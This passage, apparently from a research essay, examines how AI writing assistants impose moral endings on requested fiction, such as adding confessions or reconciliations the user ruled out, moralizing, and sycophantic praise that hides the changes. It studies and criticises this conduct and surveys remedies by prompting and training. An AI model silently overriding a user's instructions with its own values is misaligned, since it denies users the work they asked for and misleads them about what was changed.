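| The missing money was a loan repayment | No, the user asked for a thief | No | Rewrite the plot | Imposition |
| The assistant declines and offers a story about honesty | No | Yes | Ask again or try another model | Unjustified refusal, but no imposition |

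Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the confession or the loan is worse. The confession adds a definite moral, part of which is contested. The loan takes more work to remove, but the moral value it adds is harder to identify. Perhaps it is a wish that nobody in the family had done wrong. The refusal uses the developer's values to limit what the user can get, but it doesn't put them into the user's work.

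Small changes to the request would change these judgments. If the user had asked for a fable with the same plot, the narrator's remark would be welcome, but the confession would still break the instruction. If the user had not specified an ending, a single confession would be an ordinary default.

### Who decides how the story ends

The first argument for calling these changes an imposition is that the user is the story's author. The user chose the crime, the victim and the outcome, and may publish the story under their own name. If the assistant replaces the outcome, readers will think the assistant's moral is the user's.

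Overriding someone's choice for their own good is *paternalism*, which is easiest to defend when it prevents a serious injury to that person. A story about an unpunished thief doesn't injure the adult who asked for it, so an assistant that reforms the thief overrides the user's taste without preventing any injury.

When a user doesn't say how a story should end, some default is unavoidable, as defenders of the assistant can point out, but the assistant doesn't have to choose the same kind of ending every time. If the user says that nobody ever finds out, the ending is already specified and the assistant doesn't need a default.

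Users may also fail to notice the change. Li and colleagues class moralizing as a "dark pattern". Designers usually use this term for interfaces that trick people, but Li and colleagues extend it to subtle behaviours that suppress or distort creative work. They suspect that many of these behaviours are by-products of safety training, so the label doesn't imply that anyone meant to deceive. In 91.7% of their sessions, most annotators also found *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and praise, although they often disagreed about how much was excessive. An assistant's praise for a writer's idea could make a change to its outcome harder to spot.

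Users can undo some steering by revising the story. A user who dislikes the dawn confession can cut it in a minute, but only after noticing it. If the assistant has instead made the brother a bully in every scene, the user has to rewrite most of the story to remove the excuse. The writers in Jo and Raghavan's experiment changed the wording of their drafts more than the underlying narrative, so revision probably works best against the most conspicuous changes.

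A model's habit is a bigger problem than an editor's because it affects everyone who uses the model, while an editor who dislikes unpunished crime affects only one publisher's books. In StoryScope, machine-written stories resolved through acceptance 20 percentage points more often than human-written ones. If that gap held for the stories users request, a million of them would include 200,000 more of these endings than a million human-written stories.

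But many readers may like such endings. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people in 14 language groups to choose between morals for the same story summaries. Over more than 2,100 choices, participants preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones in every comparison. This is evidence that people like clearly stated lessons, but participants always chose between two morals and couldn't ask for a story without one.

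Suppose 70% of users want a reconciliation and 30% don't. If the assistant knows nothing about the individual user, it will satisfy 70% of users by always writing a reconciliation. If it picked endings at random in the same proportions, it would satisfy only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The majority's taste is therefore a good argument for a default.

Now suppose that half the users say which ending they want, with the same split between the two. An assistant that follows their instructions and writes reconciliations for everyone else satisfies 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70%, or 85% of users. If it ignores the instructions, it satisfies only 70%. The majority's preference for reconciliation supports making it the default, but not overriding users' instructions. Even as a default, it gives the wrong ending to all the users in the minority who don't specify one.

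A developer may still decline to have its model write some things, as a ghostwriter may turn down a job. But that right doesn't cover accepting the job and delivering a book with a different ending without telling the client. If the ghostwriter had refused openly, the client could have hired someone else. An assistant that writes a milder story and explains what it left out also lets the user look elsewhere.

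Since edifying endings are probably a side effect of training, it isn't obvious whose values they impose. Hua and Raley (2026) argue in *Optimization Is Not All You Need* that the raters whose preferences go into a reward model tend to reflect educated, institutional, English-speaking norms. If so, the values come from people who never saw the user's request and didn't intend to change the story. The user's story still changes. The developer is less blameworthy at first because it didn't intend this either, but leaving the habit in place after learning of it is a choice.

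### Nahum Tate's happy *King Lear*

People were giving stories more moral endings long before AI. At the end of Shakespeare's *King Lear*, Lear carries in the body of his daughter Cordelia and dies of grief. In 1681 the poet Nahum Tate published a version in which Lear saves Cordelia, recovers his crown and passes it to her. Lear also gives her in marriage to Edgar, who ends the play by saying that "Truth and Vertue shall at last succeed".

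Tate made the change openly. The title page carries his name and describes the play as "Reviv'd with Alterations". In a signed dedication, he explains that he added a love story between Edgar and Cordelia to make the plot more plausible. This led him to a happy ending, he writes, because otherwise he would have had to cover the stage with dead bodies.

He also defended the ending on grounds of craft, quoting the poet John Dryden's argument that "'tis more difficult to Save than 'tis to Kill", because a writer always has a dagger or a cup of poison available but needs skill to make a rescue believable. The prologue calls morals necessary for the age, and the epilogue gives the audience absolute power to damn Tate's part of the play.

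Joseph Addison complained that the play had lost half its beauty, while Samuel Johnson, who had found Cordelia's death almost unbearable to read, sided with Tate. Some form of Tate's version remained standard on the English stage until 1838. When the actor Edmund Kean restored the tragic ending in 1823, audiences disliked it, and he returned to Tate's after a few performances.

Tate's case gives some support to the argument from popular taste, and it shows that openness alone may not be enough to displace an edifying ending. But Shakespeare's text stayed in print, so readers could compare the two versions and actors could eventually go back to the original. A user whose bookkeeper confesses can't do the same, because the story they asked for hasn't been written. They may also put their name to the model's moral without realizing it, whereas Tate chose his own.

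### The Hays Code and *Rebecca*

The Motion Picture Production Code, or Hays Code, covered most films from the major American studios between 1934 and 1968. The studios adopted it largely to avoid government censorship. Films had to show crime being punished and could not make criminals sympathetic. Joseph Breen ran the enforcement office for its first twenty years and could withhold the seal of approval that a film needed.

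Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* broke these rules, because Maxim de Winter murders his first wife and gets away with it. According to *Censorship of Alfred Hitchcock's 1940 Movie* (2015), Breen read a script for Alfred Hitchcock's film and wrote to the producer, David O. Selznick, objecting to "the story of a murderer, who is permitted to go off 'scot free'".

In the finished film, Rebecca dies by accident and Maxim only conceals her death. The blog Stars and Letters (2019) quotes Selznick's protest that the film had become "the story of a man who buried a wife who was killed accidentally". An assistant makes a similar change to the bakery story when it turns the stolen money into a forgotten loan.

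Selznick knew what he had lost, who had demanded it and why. Filmmakers could also negotiate with Breen or get around him. Breen insisted that nothing suggest a sexual relationship between Rebecca and her housekeeper, Mrs Danvers, yet the scenes he had singled out stayed in the film. Breen's letters also show why it matters whether a value is contested. He used the same authority against an unpunished murder, which nearly everyone condemns, and against a hint of love between women, which many people would now defend.

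The Code's supporters argued that films played to mixed audiences that included children, so a studio couldn't suit each viewer. This argument doesn't carry over to assistants, because an assistant writes for one user at a time and can follow that person's instructions.

Hua and Raley write that the academies, schools and editors that once set standards for language had judges who "could be argued with", while training by optimization allows no appeal. This contrast is slightly overstated, because a user can object to an ending and often get another one. But the objection changes only that conversation. The user has no one like Breen to write to about the default, and a reward model gives a score without reasons.

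### Whether a better moral makes a better story

Tate thought he had improved *Lear*, and someone might likewise defend the bookkeeper's confession as a good editor's change. Philosophers disagree about whether a work's moral character affects its value as art. *How Not to Defend Aesthetic Autonomism* (Eker, 2025) defines *autonomism* as the view that a work's aesthetic value is independent of its moral value. On this view, the confession can't improve the story simply by being honest. It would have to improve something like the structure or the suspense.

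Noël Carroll, the philosopher who defined closure, defends *moderate moralism*, the view that a moral flaw in a work is sometimes also an artistic flaw. A story depends on readers responding as intended, and an offensive outlook can prevent this. A comic novel about a murderer fails as comedy if readers are too disgusted by the killings to laugh.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* contrasts Carroll's view with the *moderate autonomism* of Anderson and Dean, who accept that people can judge art morally but keep that judgment separate from the artistic one. On their view, the novel fails as art because nobody laughs and fails morally because of its outlook. The same passages may cause both failures, but neither failure is the reason for the other.

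Berys Gaut's *ethicism* goes further than Carroll's view. According to *Art, Emotion and Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gaut holds that an aesthetically relevant ethical flaw always counts against a work's aesthetic value, and that an ethical merit counts in its favour under the same condition. How much either counts can vary, so other qualities may outweigh it.

Gaut's best-known argument concerns the responses that a work asks for:

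1. A work shows its attitude by asking for responses, such as admiration for a character.
2. If such a response would be unethical, readers have a reason to withhold it.
3. Asking for a response that readers have reason to withhold is a failure in the work as art.

Stear (2020), in *Fatal prescription*, replies that Gaut's argument depends on confusing two ways a story can ask for a response. A story may invite readers to enjoy the bookkeeper's escape while they read, which affects how well the story works, or it may endorse that reaction to real thefts, which affects its ethics.

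Even if Gaut is right, his theory doesn't support the confession. The ethical flaw would lie in the story's attitude toward the theft, and a story can condemn a thief who is never caught. When the bookkeeper passes the bread to a brother who still trusts her, the scene may appal readers more than a confession would. A lesson could also count as an ethical merit and still make the story worse overall, for example by spoiling that scene.

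*Radical moralism* gives morality the most weight. Hulbert (2026) describes it as the view that a moral fault makes a work's aesthetic value irrelevant, and names Tolstoy as a proponent. Even a radical moralist would have to show that leaving a fictional thief unpunished is a moral fault.

An imposed moral can improve a work. The Hays Code ruled out letting the adulterous lovers in *Casablanca* stay together, and the scene where the hero gives up the woman he loves became one of the film's most famous. But the quality of an ending doesn't determine who has the right to choose it. If an assistant's developer believes confessions make better stories, the assistant can suggest one and let the user decide.

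### Moral advice, political slant and cultural norms

Assistants can impose values outside fiction too. Unrequested moral advice is the easiest form of this to recognize. A user who gets an ethics warning at the top of a business plan can disagree with it and use the rest. A user can likewise find and delete the narrator's remark about stolen money.

Political slant is harder to detect. A summary of a tax proposal might include only accurate statements but leave out one side's best argument. A reader who suspects this can check other sources for what is missing. The possible harm is greater than in most fiction because the summary could affect a vote. However, the experiment with eight weeks of covert argument found only a very small effect on opinions.

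Cultural norms can influence an assistant's answers even when the subject isn't political. Wu and Piper took summaries of 14 novels from different countries, translated each into 14 languages and collected 588 morals from people. They then asked models to write morals as native speakers from the relevant countries. Nearly all the models' morals were more alike across languages than the human ones. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

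The models also expressed recognizable values more often. Wu and Piper had one model and then another label each moral using ten basic values from psychology.

| Model that labelled the morals | Human morals expressing none of the ten values | Machine morals expressing none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The two labelling models clearly applied different standards, but under both sets of labels, the tested models favoured common values such as security and benevolence over rarer ones such as power and pleasure more than people did.

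The study doesn't show that cultures differ greatly in the lessons they draw. The morals people drew from the same story were only slightly more alike within a language than between languages, by 0.011 on a similarity scale, and that difference could be due to chance. The study also had models interpret summaries, not write stories.

Still, the results suggest that keeping to widely shared values doesn't remove the problem. Wu and Piper cite Aesop's fable in which a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. One reader might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with plenty should share. Hardly anyone objects to hard work, but a model that always drew that lesson would leave out readers who draw the other one.

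Such choices are harder to notice in fiction because the plot conveys the message. When an assistant tells a user that families should forgive, the user can reply that some wrongs are too serious, but if the assistant keeps writing stories in which a brother forgives his sister, it has made no claim for the user to dispute. Each reconciliation may be plausible, and the pattern is visible only across many stories that no single user reads.

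Wu and Piper cite psychological research suggesting that values conveyed implicitly can be more persuasive than direct moral instruction. Nobody has shown this effect for assistants' stories, and readers may discount events they know are invented. An unwanted ending usually harms the user less than a slanted account of a medical treatment or an election. But users who are likely to complain about a lecture on theft probably won't complain about another story in which a brother forgives, so a developer that relies on complaints will probably miss the habit.

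## Getting the requested ending, by prompt and by training

A user who wants the bookkeeper to escape can describe the ending in more detail, have the model plan before it writes, and cut whatever it adds. Developers' remedies take longer but help everyone who uses the model. Few studies of either approach have looked at endings directly, so some of the advice to writers is based only on writing craft.

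### Fixing the last event

A request for "a dark story about a theft" leaves the model to decide how dark the ending should be. It is safer to name the last event and rule out whatever might undo it. For the bakery story, the request could include these lines:

> The last scene is Sunday lunch, and the bookkeeper passes her brother the bread. He never learns that she took the money, and she never tells anyone. The apprentice does not come back. Leave open whether her brother suspects her. End the story with this scene, without an epilogue or any comment on what it means.

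Tian and colleagues tested something similar on GPT-4. Their prompts specified a story arc, the number of major rises and falls, and the main character's situation at the beginning and end. The table shows how often GPT-4 produced the requested arc.

| Requested arc | How it ends | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a Hole | Well | 71% |
| Icarus | Badly | 67% |
| Oedipus | Badly | 64% |
| Rags to Riches | Well | 57% |
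| Double Man in a Hole | Well | 54% |
| Cinderella | Well | 33% |
| Riches to Rags | Badly | 33% |

When the prompt requested a particular arc, GPT-4 succeeded 54% of the time on average. It succeeded 55% of the time on the three arcs with bad endings and 54% on the four with good endings. These figures don't show that GPT-4 has more trouble with bad endings in general, though Tian and colleagues conclude that it struggles with falling plots such as Riches to Rags. Asking for an arc also made a large difference. Riches to Rags accounted for 1.3% of the plots GPT-4 wrote without such instructions, but GPT-4 succeeded in a third of its attempts when the prompt requested it.

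Specifying arcs also made the stories more varied. Annotators judged the sets written to specified arcs more varied overall in 68% of comparisons, and the sets written from ordinary outlines more varied in 23%. The paper reports the difference between those shares as a 45% gain in diversity. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 22 comparisons, and with so few, the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

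In one of the stories written to an arc, a man named Tom makes his way through a burning manor and realizes at the end that the woman in white has been leading him to his death. An annotator welcomed this as a change from other stories that were "extremely positive".

An arc doesn't determine whether the narrator adds a lesson, so the request has to rule out a lesson separately. Naming a question that must stay open is also worthwhile, because the models Brei and colleagues tested usually resolved their main characters' situations. Both suggestions are craft advice that nobody seems to have tested.

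### Planning before drafting

The evidence for planning is better. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write an outline and then a story, in three versions. The first used a plain outline. In the second, GPT-4 had to mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax in its outline, using definitions in the prompt. In the third, the researchers replaced GPT-4's setback and climax with ones written by people. Annotators then ranked the three stories, and the table shows how often each came first.

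| Ranked first for | Plain outline | GPT-4's own turning points | Human setback and climax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspense | 7.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Emotional effect | 14.6% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Overall preference | 13.5% | 43.8% | 44.9% |

The paper's figure of over 40% for suspense is again the difference between two shares, 48.3% and 7.9%, so it doesn't mean that the stories were 40% more suspenseful.

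The human events were often more compelling, but they sometimes made the rest of the plot illogical. A writer with a fixed ending should therefore give it to the model before it plans anything. If the writer adds the ending to a finished outline instead, the bookkeeper could confess in scene four but still be undiscovered in scene five.

Sui and colleagues used a much more detailed plan with newer models. Their method has three steps:

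1. The model reads or recalls a well-regarded short story and divides it into seven *beats*, or units of action. For each one it notes what happens, which technique the author used and what made it memorable.
2. It adapts the beats to the new idea. The plan records each beat's purpose, what the reader learns, what the story withholds, where the tension comes from and how the stakes rise.
3. It writes the story from the plan.

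They tested the method on 32 prompts and scored the results with 100-Endings, their measure of how hard an ending is to predict. The scores below cover the last fifth of each story. *New Yorker* fiction scored 0.607, and the final column shows how much of the gap to that score the plan closed.

| Model | Without a plan | With a plan | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
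| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

Sui and colleagues say the method closes roughly half the gap, which somewhat overstates the Sonnet result and doesn't fit the Opus result. All three gains were statistically significant, however, and scores on the EQ-Bench rubric didn't change significantly. The researchers have not yet tested the steps separately, so it's unclear whether the borrowed beats or the detailed plan produced most of the gain.

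A less predictable ending can still be a confession, but a writer can protect an ending by using the plan's place for what the story withholds. For the beat where the brother sends the apprentice away, the writer could note there that the brother remembers the office key and never looks at the flour account.

Planning tools can also push toward closure. The more elaborate plans in *Fabula*, Google DeepMind's app for writers, list the story's crucial uncertainties and answer each one before any scene is written. A writer who wants the brother's suspicions left open would have to change that part of the plan, perhaps by noting that the reader never finds out.

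### Drafting in parts

Fabula writes its scripts one beat at a time, usually in up to ten lines, and the user can edit or regenerate any part. No study seems to have tested whether this approach produces fewer edifying endings, so the argument for it is based on writing craft.

The main advantage of working scene by scene is control over the ending. If the writer asks only for the lunch scene and ends the story there, the model has less opportunity to add an epilogue in which the bookkeeper visits her brother at dawn. If the brother has turned into a bully, the writer also sees it while only one scene needs fixing.

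Models can lose track of earlier instructions in a long exchange, so the writer should repeat the instructions about the ending when asking for the final scene. It may also help to paste in the approved scenes without the conversation about them, since friendly discussion between scenes could soften the characters.

### Asking for several endings

Before requesting the last scene, the writer can ask for a list of ten possible endings, one sentence each. Reading ten sentences takes less time than reading two full drafts, and the list quickly shows which endings the model favours. If the bookkeeper confesses in seven of the ten, the writer knows to rule out a confession.

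*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al.) recommends asking for several answers together with the probability of each. A request for a single ending tends to produce the most typical one, while a request for several with probabilities encourages the model to include unlikely ones, which a writer can then choose from. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, so they are useful for ranking the endings but shouldn't be read as measured frequencies.

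To get variety, Fabula can also prompt the model repeatedly to avoid its earlier suggestions, and the app discards suggestions whose meaning is too close to stored ones.

Repeated prompting has limits, though. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for stories far different from the ones it had already written. The results were still less varied than those from small models trained on many human answers to each prompt. The endings in a list may also differ only in their details, with a confession at dawn, one in church and one by letter. The writer can prevent this by specifying how the endings should differ, for example by asking for three in which she is caught, three in which she isn't and three that leave it open.

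### Checking the last page

The last step is to read the final paragraphs for four kinds of addition:

- remorse that the request didn't mention
- a gift, apology or stroke of luck that makes up for the harm
- a sentence explaining what the events mean
- a scene after the one that was supposed to be last

This is also craft advice, though research on editing offers some guidance. Asking for better prose is unlikely to help, judging by the rewritten Gemini stories in Russell and colleagues' study. A general request to revise may even do harm, since grammar edits harmed some essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues.

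Having the model point out sentences is therefore better than having it rewrite them. The writer can ask it to list every sentence in the last 200 words in which someone regrets, forgives or explains, then delete the unwanted ones by hand. The list can miss details such as a brother whose cruelty excuses the theft, so the writer still has to read the whole story.

### Training for variety

Developers have mostly tried to make stories more varied. Chung and colleagues did this by giving a weight to each pair of preferred and rejected answers in DPO:

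training loss = δ × ordinary DPO loss

Here δ is the *deviation* of the preferred story, or how far it is from the other stories written to the same prompt. The researchers rescale the weights for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the average is 1.

Suppose four people answer the bakery prompt. Three write reconciliations that are 0.2 apart from each other by some distance measure, and the fourth writes a story in which the bookkeeper escapes, which is 0.8 from each of the others. The average distance is 0.4 for each reconciliation and 0.8 for the escape. Subtracting 0.4 and rescaling gives each reconciliation a weight of 0 and the escape a weight of 4, so the model learns only from the escape.

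That example is extreme because it has so few answers. When Chung and colleagues limited their data to four answers per prompt, quality fell, possibly because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but reduced variety somewhat.

The training data came from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt, and readers' votes measured quality. Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They judged the trained 8-billion-parameter model more varied than GPT-4o in every comparison, and said it had the best story in 68% of comparisons, against 24% for GPT-4o. They judged it more varied than a model trained with ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, with no significant difference in quality.

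Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," GPT-4o wrote four stories about self-doubt, and in three of them a partner offers support. The trained model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to take a life, a family that hunts marine spirits, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. In its fourth story, a couple with dark secrets shelter from a storm and think about redemption, so a varied set can still contain an edifying story.

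*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers go into the pairs. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The method then pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring answers with the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones, whereas standard DPO would usually pair the best with the worst.

A setting called ρ determines how close the preferred answer must be to the highest score, and the rejected answer to the lowest, as a share of the score range. If the reward model's scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30%, the preferred answer must score at least 9 and the rejected one at most 5. An ending that leaves wrongdoing unpunished and scores 8.5 can't become the preferred answer, however rare it is. The method can therefore promote only the bleak endings that the reward model already scores highly, which is a serious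 limit if reward models undervalue bleak endings as they did the human-written stories in *StoryAlign*.

The paper's headline gain for stories, 74.6% more diversity than DPO with a 6.4% drop in quality, comes from a task in which the model lists five words for a story with a given title. The researchers also used those words to prompt one-paragraph stories. At the same setting, these stories contained 15% more distinct words than the DPO stories (814 against 708), and their average reward was about 2% lower.

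Neither method specifies which kind of variety to keep. Most measures of meaning place a reconciliation on the moon far from one in a bakery, so training could reward new settings without changing the endings. In their Olmo study, Li and colleagues similarly criticize both methods for working on words and embedding distances without specifying which narrative properties are worth preserving.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became less varied under training designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the data. A developer who uses such a method should therefore count endings directly, even if the general diversity score has risen.

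A third approach goes back to the base model. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), researchers train the base model further on varied fiction, then add back part of what made the original model an assistant:

new model = retrained base + λ × (original assistant − original base)

The formula subtracts one model's weights from the other's, and λ is the share of the difference to restore. If λ is too small, the model may ignore the instruction that nobody finds out. If it is too large, the old default may return along with the ability to follow instructions.

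### Training on human fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The models and trained writers then wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in those authors' styles. Readers, including 28 people from graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers, compared the excerpts without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

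With ordinary prompting, the writing-programme readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, choosing the machine's for quality only about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13). After fine-tuning, they chose the machine's excerpt 58% of the time for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

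The researchers quote the novelist Vauhini Vara, who finds ChatGPT's voice upbeat and says that "great endings aren't upbeat". However, their experiment didn't test endings. Both the writers and the models wrote short excerpts from detailed prompts that specified what to include.

Copying is a significant drawback of fine-tuning. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a natural exercise for a writing assistant. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

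Those percentages combine 100 attempts at each passage and count any match of at least five words. When the training and test authors differed, about three-quarters of the matched words came in runs of five to nine words. A user who generates one story would see far less copying. Still, before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no copied run longer than 26 words.

Fine-tuning on books that are out of copyright still carries a risk of copying. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels led models to reproduce about as much copyrighted text as fine-tuning on Murakami's did, apparently because it reactivated what they had memorized in pretraining. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little, but those stories are likely to teach the edifying default endings the developer wants to remove.

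Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which as few as ten adversarial examples broke it and even harmless data could damage it. A developer who trains a model on crime novels should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards and search the model's output for copied passages.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses human stories differently. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several stories for one prompt and a judge scores them. Training makes stories that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *POLARIS* adds a human story to each group as a high-scoring anchor.

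If four machine stories score 6, 6, 7 and 7, their average is 6.5 and training reinforces the two that scored 7. Adding a human story that scores 9 raises the average to 7. Training then no longer reinforces those two machine stories and pushes the model toward the human one. This could weaken a default ending that gets reinforced only because every machine story in the group shares it.

In a blind test, people preferred the resulting 9-billion-parameter model to the one it started from and rated it about equal to a model three times its size. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on stories of up to 4,000 words, and it kept its quality at up to three times that length. These results concern overall quality and length. The effect on endings probably depends on the human stories used as anchors, since one that ends in forgiveness would reinforce forgiveness. A model also scores the machine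 stories, and it could favour familiar endings.

### Rewarding the requested ending

Training for variety mainly affects the endings a model writes by default. To keep the model from overriding a requested ending, a developer has to reward it for doing what the user asked. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a score for writing quality with an objective check of whether the text meets its instructions. The paper reports gains in both across models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, the score rose from 83.36% to 86.65%, and experts preferred the new method's writing in 72.75% of comparisons.

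A fixed rule can't check an ending, but a developer could have a model check it during training, if people have first checked the model's accuracy on each kind of ending.

The earlier formula for reward training shows why this could work. In the example with β at 0.1, an extra reward of 0.5 for happy endings cut sad ones from 30% of stories to 0.29%. Suppose the user asks for a sad ending and the model earns 1 extra point for following that request. Sad endings then earn 0.5 more than happy ones, and their share rises to 98.5%. If the request doesn't mention the ending, the extra point doesn't apply and the share stays at 0.29%. A model could therefore become very good at following requests without any improvement in its defaults.

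A gentler addition could be to adapt the recognition training that Dierking and colleagues used on everyday dilemmas. For fiction, this would mean training a model to tell repentant endings from unrepentant ones, but this is untested.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) takes another approach, adding penalties to a reward model as training proceeds. For creative writing, a penalty added at step 10 covers dialogue that only sounds profound, and one added at step 40 covers stakes that escalate to a cosmic scale. A penalty added at step 85 covers stories that build a whole society, around toothpaste or bridge engineering for example, as a transparent allegory for "a single emotional lesson". This is the only training method described here that explicitly targets lessons.

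A penalty on every lesson would also lower the score of a fable whose moral the user requested. The penalty should apply only when the request doesn't call for a lesson, so the scorer needs to see both the request and the story.

The table lists what the published results for each remedy cover.

| Study | Remedy | What the results cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Arcs and turning points in the prompt | Story arcs, suspense, variety, preference |
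| Sui and colleagues | Detailed plan | Predictability of the ending, rubric scores |
| Chung and colleagues | Extra weight for unusual stories | Variety, quality |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Unusual good answers as the preferred ones | Variety of words, reward scores |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Fine-tuning on one author | Preference for style and quality |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Human story as an anchor | Preference, quality, length |
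| Liao and colleagues | Reward for following instructions | Instruction following, preference |

Only the first two say anything about how stories end, and neither counted lessons, remorse or forgiveness.

### An acceptance test

A developer who has tried one of these remedies needs a test that would catch both too little change and too much. One design uses 100 prompts that the model has not seen in training, 25 for each of four endings:

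- **Happy.** The main character gets what they wanted and keeps it.
- **Tragic.** A specified loss occurs, and nothing reverses it or presents it as for the best.
- **Unresolved.** The story never answers a specified question.
- **Unpunished.** A specified wrong goes undiscovered, the wrongdoer shows no remorse, and no accident or illness punishes them instead.

The developer gives the same prompts to the model before and after retraining. Readers who don't know which version wrote a story mark whether it follows the request. The numbers in this table are invented.

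| Requested ending (25 prompts each) | Before | After careful retraining | After training toward bleakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 24 | 24 | 4 |
| Tragic | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| Unresolved | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Unpunished | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Total | 66 | 87 | 68 |

The developer should set the pass mark in advance, for example at least 20 out of 25 for every type of ending. The carefully retrained model passes. The bleak model fails badly on happy endings and narrowly on unpunished ones, because a model that makes every story miserable might also harm a character who is meant to get away with something. The bookkeeper is meant to have a pleasant lunch, for example, but the model might have her house burn down first.

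The separate scores are essential because the bleak model's total is slightly better than the original's, at 68 against 66. On the 75 prompts for tragic, unresolved and unpunished endings, it scores 64, one more than the carefully retrained model. A developer who tested only those prompts would therefore choose the bleak model, even though it fails on 21 of the 25 prompts for happy endings.

Twenty-five prompts per type are enough to detect a collapse like that, but too few to detect a modest decline reliably. By the usual sample-size formula, the developer would need about 94 prompts requesting happy endings to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in compliance from 96% to 84%.

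The test also covers only overrides. To check defaults, the developer should add a batch of requests that leave the ending open and record how the stories end. The bleak model would fail here too if nearly all of these stories ended in ruin, since it would have replaced one stock ending with another.
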